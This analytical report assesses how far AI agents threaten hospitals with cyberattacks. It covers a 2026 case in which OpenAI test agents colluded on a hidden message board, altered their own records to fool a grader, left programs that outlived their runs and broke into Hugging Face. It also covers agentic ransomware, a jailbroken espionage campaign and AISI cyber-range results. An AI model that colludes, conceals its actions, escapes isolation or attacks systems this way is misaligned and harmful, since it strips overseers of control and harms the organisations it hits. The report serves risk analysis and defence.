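Another objection is to the many news reports that blamed "rogue AI" for the summer's incidents at AI companies. In AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blames negligence for the Hugging Face hack and rejects the idea that a super-capable AI went rogue. In the same article, Vishal Misra of Columbia says that "no security engineer would ever let that system run" and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it.

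OpenAI's records largely support Misra's view. In rare cases during training, agents had learned to pass messages through improvised channels, and the training process reinforced the habit. Some had also earned rewards by breaking into off-limits parts of their environment. The test then gave them a reason to do it again. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. More worryingly, OpenAI reports that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating. The reward was enough to teach them concealment, even though they may have had no other purpose.

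Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of the negligence argument in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days between the first warning sign and the end of the experiments. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but nobody shut anything down. Further alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but did not find and stop the last of them until 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They warn investigators that examining why the models misbehaved, instead of what managers decided, would help the company build its defence.

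Others reply that the negligence keeps recurring. Nguyen and colleagues mention at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests, though these incidents seem to have been smaller. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees a growing gap between what AI can do and how reliably anyone can control it, and quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (CNAS, 2026). If several leading companies make similar mistakes within months, it is unsafe to assume that the next company will be careful.

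Lax security explains how the agents got out, but not how they then broke into a well-defended company, which took real ability. A weak model in the same badly secured environment would have failed its test. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of an attack like this, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks.

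The negligence argument gives good reason to think that better-run laboratories would prevent escapes, but escapes are only part of the danger to hospitals. The argument barely applies to criminals, who send their agents out on purpose. Anscombe, who also blames human failure for the July incident, concedes that criminals will not limit their agents.

### Whether people can keep control

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute calls himself an optimist about AI. He told CBS News that television and the internet also seemed very dangerous when they were new, and that people can keep control of AI by checking who has access to it, monitoring what they do with it and regulating its use. Matt Chessen of RAND, by contrast, thinks swarms already do more than people can supervise. Lee's approach also works less well on open-weight models than on commercial ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing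 critic of AI hype, points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that attackers could strip the safeguards from open-weight models, although such models also helped Hugging Face contain the July attack.

In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the commentator Andrew Sharp is more dismissive. He calls the damage at Hugging Face "exceptionally limited" and recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, an early text generator, too dangerous to release. He also objects that the predictions assume people will be helpless to intervene. The poor record is a fair reason to doubt Amodei's dates but a weak reason to doubt the July break-in, which is on record at two companies. People did intervene after the ransomware attack on Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, but restoring everything still took eight weeks.

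Some sceptics went further and called the incident a marketing stunt. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* rejects this because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up in a matter involving the police. Marcus stresses that the usual safeguards might have prevented the attack, and that the system set itself no high-level goals and "was just trying to cheat on a test". He still expects more such incidents, since every safeguard built so far has proved permeable.

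### What this means for hospitals

Wisniewski, Bambenek and Janosik were talking about organisations in general, but their argument may fit hospitals better than most. Criminals were disrupting hospitals long before AI agents existed, so the question is how much AI adds to that danger. The yearly harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm from each success. On the sceptical view, AI raises the number of attempts and perhaps the share that succeed, but has much less effect on the harm from each success, which depends heavily on how long the hospital takes to rebuild its systems. A hospital that accepts this view would spend its money on patching, passwords and recovery, and would not need to know whether an agent or a person was attacking.

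This reasoning is weakest when outages overlap, because ambulance diversion works only while other nearby hospitals are open. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of being offline on a given day. Both would be offline on 1 day in 10,000. If faster attacks doubled each hospital's chance, that would rise to 4 days in 10,000. The risk of both being offline therefore grows faster than the number of attacks, and an attack on a supplier that both hospitals use would raise it further.

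The other camp also thinks that agents could do more harm once they are inside a hospital. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the consequences could have been much worse if the July agents had behaved similarly inside a hospital or power grid. This is plausible because hospital systems depend heavily on one another, but it is conjecture.

### Where the camps agree and where they part

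The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. OpenAI's statement that the rules of intrusion stay the same matches Wisniewski's view, though the same OpenAI report calls agent collectives a "dramatic shift" in what attackers can do. Both sides recommend the usual defences. OpenAI goes further, saying that defenders should never assume any single control is fully robust and should make attackers defeat several independent ones. Both sides also have some self-interest. Sophos, ESET and Expel sell conventional protection, so they benefit from the message that the fundamentals still work.

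What remains is disagreement over four questions of fact.

| Question | People who expect serious disruption soon | People who expect faster versions of familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: how much of an attack can agents complete without a person? | Nearly all of it, and the rest soon | Many of the steps, but a person picks the victim and the purpose |
| Coordination: do agents that share discoveries achieve more than the same agents working separately? | Yes, because each can build on what the others find | They mainly save time |
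| Access to hospitals: can agents get into hospitals, or into suppliers that many hospitals share, more easily than today's criminals? | Yes, because agents can try every old flaw and find new ones | They use the same openings, which criminals can already buy |
| Defence: can hospitals close gaps and react as fast as agents attack? | No, because repairs take months or years | Yes, if they do the basics well and can respond at any hour |

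If agents prove highly autonomous but gain little from coordination, hospitals will mostly face more of the kinds of attacks they already know. A simultaneous attack on a whole region's hospitals is much more likely if coordination helps and attackers can get in through a shared supplier.

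## Can AI agents carry out a whole attack on their own?

Both camps accept that AI agents can do many of the steps of an intrusion, but they disagree about how much a person still has to do. Since late 2025, investigators have published several detailed accounts of real attacks that help answer that question, though each investigator saw only part of the attack. An AI company can read what a customer asked its model to do but cannot look inside the victim's network, while a security company usually has the victim's records but has to guess what instructions the agent received.

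### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

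The operators had built a system around Claude that split an attack into small jobs, assigned them to groups of agents and tracked the results. It relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools. A person gave Claude a target and convinced it that it was helping a legitimate security company test defences. The agents then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. They also documented each step so that a different operator could take over later.

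Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the attack. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness, attacking it and exploring what lay behind it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, agents took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the review took five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer jobs, people accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples. Anthropic's higher estimate of the human share, 10 to 20% of the effort, presumably also includes work such as choosing targets.

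It is unclear whether the attack needed those approvals. Spies have reason to want them even if an agent could manage alone, since one careless step can expose an operation. But the operators also had reason to check the agents' work, because Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

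The 80 to 90% figure is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic inferred it mainly from the pace of requests, which reached several per second, and from how much data the model read compared with how little text it wrote. The estimate would miss anything the operators did without Claude, so the true human share may be higher. A comparison with Anthropic's earlier cases is more informative. In an operation the company identified in June 2025, the attackers started with access they had already obtained, and people directed each stage.

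### JadePuffer

The sceptics' comments on JadePuffer were about who was responsible for it and how new it was, not what the agent did. The main account of the agent's actions is Sysdig's. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of agentic ransomware, an extortion attack whose steps an AI agent plans and carries out.

The agent got in through an internet-facing server that ran a tool for building AI applications. It used a known vulnerability, for which a fix had been available for more than a year, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. The agent collected passwords and other credentials, looked for other machines and set up a way to return. It then turned to its real target, a separate internet-facing server that held a company's working databases.

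There the agent created an administrator account for itself but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent commands that deleted the faulty account and built a working one. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, work out its cause and write a fix. The agent recovered from other failures in a similar way. When a command to delete a database failed, for example, its next attempt addressed the specific cause. A conventional attack script would have stopped or repeated the same command.

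The agent then encrypted all 1,342 of the configuration records it found, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It had generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. It then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. Clark also could not tell where the payment address in the note came from. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, because the same address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. But the address also belongs to a live wallet with hundreds of transactions, so the operator may have chosen it.

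Clark's evidence that an AI was at work is good. The code was full of comments explaining each choice, which human attackers rarely write into commands they will use once, and the agent responded to text on the server in ways that required understanding it. The evidence that the AI did everything is weaker, because Clark could not see the operator's instructions and the agent logged in to the second server with administrator credentials that Sysdig never saw it collect. If the operator supplied them, a person had already done the hardest part of getting into the real target, and "end-to-end" describes only the steps before and after that.

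No victim, police force or other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account when The Decoder covered it, and Sysdig sells products that detect this kind of attack. ZeroFox, which monitors criminal forums, accepts in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* that attackers have crossed a threshold, but judges that agents still produce unreliable code and are likely to make extortion demands that do not work. ZeroFox had not yet seen anyone selling a ready-made kit for agentic attacks, but it expected agents to change how lower-level ransomware criminals work within 6 to 12 months.

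### One person against more than 100 companies

By October 2026 criminals could use a free, open-source platform for running AI agents instead of buying a kit. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen criminal installations of one such platform. Their owners had left them exposed on the internet, so he could read the instructions and watch the agents work. This makes the case better evidence of autonomy than the other recorded attacks, where investigators had to infer either the instructions or the effects. Reuters also reviewed the most prolific user's activity and independently identified victims.

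That user, a Chinese speaker, outlined the preferred tactics for the agents in fewer than 100 characters. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, carrying a Reuters story, reports that from 25 September the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 online shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They succeeded at more than 100, or roughly one in twelve. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. The campaign appeared to use Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fagerland put its cost at about $5,000, which is about $50 for each success or $4 for each site tried. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the cost is an estimate and that nobody has seen a bill.

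TechRadar interprets the 23 hours as the average time the agents spent on each site, whether or not they got in. If so, the agents must have worked on dozens of sites at once to cover 1,200 in about three weeks.

The agents also showed some ingenuity. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched public records for connected systems and located a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that he had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision but no longer thinks so.

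The victims' accounts make the breaches look less serious than the number suggests. Home appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents reached a standalone site that held only product support information. Farm equipment maker Deere found no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a website that an outside supplier ran for it. NDTV says Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. According to TechRadar, the attacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later. The agents automated the first stage of an intrusion on a large scale, but there is no published evidence that they moved from the websites into the companies' internal networks. A similar breach of a hospital's public website would be a nuisance, but much less disruptive than losing the EHR, which would force every ward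 to use paper records.

Other attacks in the same months went beyond websites. The Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. It also traced breaches at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records to another campaign run with agents. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. OpenCode's founder said an autonomous model had been attacking without a break for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money.

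Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that such attacks are becoming more common because models have become much better at coding and can now operate other software. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois added that agents can run day and night at a fraction of what human attackers cost. At $4 a site, the one-in-twelve success rate is a good return, though it would be a poor one for a skilled person spending a day on each site.

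### The 3AM attack on a group of schools

3AM is a gang that rents its ransomware to other criminals. In September 2026, one of its partners attacked a group of schools in the UK. Baciu investigated the attack for the security company Bitdefender and concludes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person and an AI model shared the work.

Baciu infers from the timing of the commands that a person was choosing each task and a model was handling the retries. On 13 September the attacker sent a command to another machine, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, sent a slightly changed version 49 seconds after that, and sent a complete rewrite 47 seconds later. A person usually needs longer to rewrite a command than to change one word, while a model takes about the same time for both. Across nine retries, the gaps ranged from 40 to 101 seconds however much the attacker had changed, but new tasks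 took minutes to begin. Some commands also contained errors typical of a model writing them without consulting the manual.

Baciu presents this as an interpretation. Bitdefender never gained access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person, rather than an agent, was copying text between a chatbot and the schools' network. It also could not determine how the attacker first got in.

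Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* describes an attack on a group of UK schools. The first recorded activity was on 10 September, when the attacker obtained stored passwords. Over the following days the attacker created administrator accounts and stole files about the schools' finances. On 19 September the attacker linked three separate account systems, so that an account from one would work in the others, and spread through the group in about three hours. The attack locked 37 machines.

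Baciu considers linking the account systems the step most suited to a model, because it is repetitive and each error message shows what to correct next. This step also matters most for hospitals, because hospital groups often have several sites with separate systems, as the schools did. Separation normally limits how far an intruder can go, but the attacker removed that limit from the inside. The researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that having a person set the goals while a model does the mechanical work makes economic sense, and they expect more attacks of this kind in 2027.

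### How long a task agents can finish

Recorded attacks reflect which models attackers used and how well they used them, while tests can measure newer models under known conditions. Many published tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, often before release.

One of AISI's measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and a set of self-contained security puzzles. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was every 8 months. At the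 faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year.

Two models released in the spring of 2026 exceeded this trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. AISI had limited both models to a small amount of computing per task, and without that limit they succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure, including that the set has only six tasks that long and that the human times are mostly expert estimates rather than measurements. The models are clearly improving, but the precise rate is uncertain.

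METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found a similar pace in software work generally. It estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR counts a task as within a model's reach if the model completes it half the time, a lower bar than AISI's. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Few of METR's tasks involve breaking into systems, but an agent that can stay on course through a day's worth of programming has the persistence that a long intrusion requires.

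Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the spring jump and found a real gain in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding new flaws. An agent that is good at exploiting flaws but no better at finding new ones is most dangerous to organisations that leave published flaws unfixed, as JadePuffer's victim did.

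### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds complete simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them on their own.

| Simulated network | Design | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 machines with weak defences; 32 steps to full control, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours | 6 of 10 attempts, by a later version of Claude Mythos Preview |
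| Cooling Tower | A small, undefended network that includes industrial control systems | 3 of 10 attempts, by the same version |
| Zero Energy | A small company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in | Every completed run, by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result did not measure its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling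 Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so a model can improve considerably without a new release. Hospitals use industrial controls for ventilation and air conditioning, and success in Cooling Tower makes an attack on such systems more plausible, though the test did not involve a hospital's equipment.

AISI had planted weaknesses in both of these networks and arranged them into a route. Zero Energy had no such route, so an agent had to find its own. AISI built this network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated company had separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol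 failed every time.

The models received an objective and a starting point on the network, with no login. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

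These results came from models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. How long that restriction offers protection depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In The Last Ones, the strongest open-weight model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model from November 2025 and then stalled. A full-length run with it cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for comparable closed models.

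If the gap stays the same, open-weight models would be able to solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview. After the later success in Zero Energy, they would have to reproduce an even larger jump.

### What the simulations leave out

Most importantly, these tests leave out people who fight back. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but Help Net Security notes that no security team was watching and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI points out that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms in the earlier networks. A real defender who notices an intruder can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, which may undo hours of the intruder's work.

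Even a small chance of detection at each step could stop many long attacks. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried an independent 2% chance that somebody would notice the agent and shut it out, about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would fail. With a 10% chance at each step, only about 3 in 100 would succeed. These figures illustrate the effect but don't predict a rate, because the steps of a real attack are not independent and an agent that knew someone was watching might behave more quietly. Still, an agent with a perfect score in an unwatched network could fail often in a watched one.

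All the simulations begin after the attacker has some access to the network, so they do not test whether models can break in from outside. The campaign against shopping sites provides evidence on that stage, because its agents started from the open internet, but not on what happens deeper in a company's network, where the simulations are most informative. Nobody has published a case or test in which agents worked unaided from the open internet through a well-run organisation's internal network and caused lasting disruption. The closest is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got in from outside but did not try to disable anything.

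The ranges also end before the attack is complete. The objective in Zero Energy was to obtain an administrator's credentials. These credentials gave a model all the access it needed to disrupt the imaginary company, but it never had to lock files across hundreds of machines while staff tried to stop it.

Some of the differences made Zero Energy easier than a real target. AISI had switched off one of the built-in protections in Windows because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The effect of other differences is less clear. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, all of which are common in real organisations. Hospitals tend to have plenty of old equipment, which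 would probably help an attacker, and plenty of cloud systems, which might slow down an attacker unfamiliar with them.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI's blog post, quoted in The Jakarta Post, describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

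### Which stages still need a person

Exploring a network is the most automated stage. Agents did it without guidance in the espionage campaign and in JadePuffer, and they do it reliably in simulations. Breaking in is automated when the target has a weakness exposed to the internet. The campaign against shopping sites is the clearest evidence, though it failed to breach 11 of every 12 sites. It is less certain that the break-in was automated in the two ransomware cases, because nobody knows how the attacker first entered the schools or where JadePuffer's database credentials came from.

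Agents' ability to gain wider access has changed the most in a year. In the 2025 campaign, a person had to authorise the agents before they used stolen passwords or entered especially sensitive systems, and some of the passwords they reported did not work. By December 2026, the best models could take over a hardened simulated network with no human help. Invented results should also matter less now, because an agent that tests its own claims, as JadePuffer did when it tried its new account, finds out within seconds that a password does not work.

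People still choose the victims, or at least the kind of victim, and in every recorded criminal case a person decided what the attack was for. But one person can make that decision for more than 1,000 targets in a single short message, so the need for human intent does little to limit the number of attacks.

The harm itself is the stage of an attack with the least evidence of agents acting alone. JadePuffer's agent is the only one in these cases known to have locked data on its own, and it left no recoverable key, so paying the ransom would have been pointless. None of the accounts describes an agent negotiating or collecting a ransom. Professional extortionists therefore have good reason to keep a person involved. An attacker who only wants to stop a hospital from working does not need a recoverable key, so an attack like JadePuffer's would have fully achieved that goal.

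### Neglected and well-defended networks

AI agents can carry out nearly all of an attack on a neglected network on their own. JadePuffer's agent used old flaws and unchanged default settings to get from first entry to destroying the data, with the one gap over the database credentials. Models that can do the same in a weakly defended simulated network have been available to at least some users since April 2026, and open-weight models are not far behind. A hospital with an unpatched server on the internet, weak separation between its systems and nobody watching its alerts would be more like these targets than like Zero Energy.

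The evidence is much thinner for a well-defended network. In the 2025 campaign, an experienced state group got into only a handful of about 30 organisations, even with people supervising the agents. The models have improved greatly since then, and Zero Energy suggests that strong security settings alone will no longer stop the best of them. But none of this work tested the newest models against a team trying to stop them. AISI said in April that it planned simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, and those results would be the most useful evidence yet.

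Until then, how long the attacks lasted is the best guide to how much an alert team could achieve. The faster model's median Zero Energy run lasted more than 15 hours, and the attacker in the schools was active for nine days before the final spread. A hospital that investigates alarms within an hour would have had many chances to intervene in either case. One that takes a day to respond would have been too late for most of the faster model's runs, but in the schools it could still have acted on any warning from the first week.

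## Do many coordinated agents achieve more than one?

In the recorded attacks by criminals and spies, agents mostly worked alone or took their tasks from a central program. The best evidence about a large group that shared its discoveries comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had intended the agents to work together. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI's offices and read the agents' messages and reasoning.

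### Why the agents were running

On 7 July OpenAI resumed testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it broke in. The instructions warned that any other method would fail. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents in the tens of thousands. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

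Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. ExploitGym estimates the share at 30 to 40%, but OpenAI found that only 22% of the tasks had never been solved by its models, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions came from cheating. An agent could still have days to spend on an impossible task, and most of the agents that looked for another way to pass had impossible tasks.

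### How isolated agents came to share messages

OpenAI ran each agent in an environment built to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But all the agents could install programs from the same internal software store, where each could see traces of what the others were fetching. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store whose names other agents could read. It created a folder whose name was a request for help, and other agents replied by creating their own folders.

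Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in the test numbered at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them posted. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board if they had hard tasks or large reasoning budgets.

This board was one of several. Agents had used an earlier one until 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the store and wiped it. They were posting again two days later, as might be expected, since training had sometimes rewarded the habit. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives the background to a case outside this test, in which OpenAI agents left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. Those agents were doing timed web research and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They shared answers and tips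 for getting around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. That group's activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI staff learned of it.

### How the agents divided the work

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate their own. Most avoided relying on this because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a grader would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting flags they had calculated. Most of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was therefore an attempt to fool a record-checking grader that apparently did not exist.

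About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over as the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Most concerned three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the agents' records, and interfering with the grading. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator.

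The first coordinator seems to have got its position largely because of its remaining budget. The later ones had made important discoveries, so the merit-based hierarchy described in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) may be accurate for them.

The agents also developed rules as they worked. An agent could own a shared resource, ask the rest to hold off, or veto a plan. When the main list of messages grew too long to read, some agents set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish keys for signing their messages. These rules worked unevenly. One agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a private dataset asked on the message board first, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing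 and went ahead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for clues about the grader. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records and asked whether any agent had a way in. The next day, one agent found the exposed credentials of 14 users and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private information, including credentials for the company's working systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. The agents got in by combining exposed credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data.

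Hundreds of agents then left their current tasks to join the attack. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. Coordinators assigned them to separate "lanes". At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that run as one system).

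By the end of the attack, the agents had run commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, taken credentials for other internal services and downloaded four private collections of source code. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

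The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. Agents proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never reached the product. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. One agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face machines and declined to use it on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. This restraint would give a hospital little protection, because an extortionist would instruct agents to do what this one avoided.

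According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its individual moves were familiar. The agents' records support this, though speed alone does not explain how hundreds of agents changed direction together within hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The cause is unexplained, but the investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget. Activity fell, but the attack continued. Almost 24 hours later, the remaining agents copied the company's private source code, and they continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

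### Missed warnings, detection and disclosure

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating and breaking into its systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
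| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was under attack | The company cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
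| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | It informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident | |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. Leech and Fraser stress that the agents wrote to one another on OpenAI's systems in English or something close to it, so the delay was not due to a secret language. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that a message board existed or why it mattered.

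The alert on 19 July concerned a separate break-in, this time at OpenAI itself, which happened after the period the outside investigators examined. CBS News quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calling the break-in probably the most alarming event of the episode, partly because no outside body has publicly assessed it.

### What coordination added

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. In the clearest case, agents worked together to find out how their answers were graded. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see the grading happen. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board after the run ended. Many attempts failed or raised false alarms, but on 11 July a program that one agent had left, with technical help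 from several others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the grading. A lone agent could not have learned this however long it worked, because its run would have ended before the report arrived.

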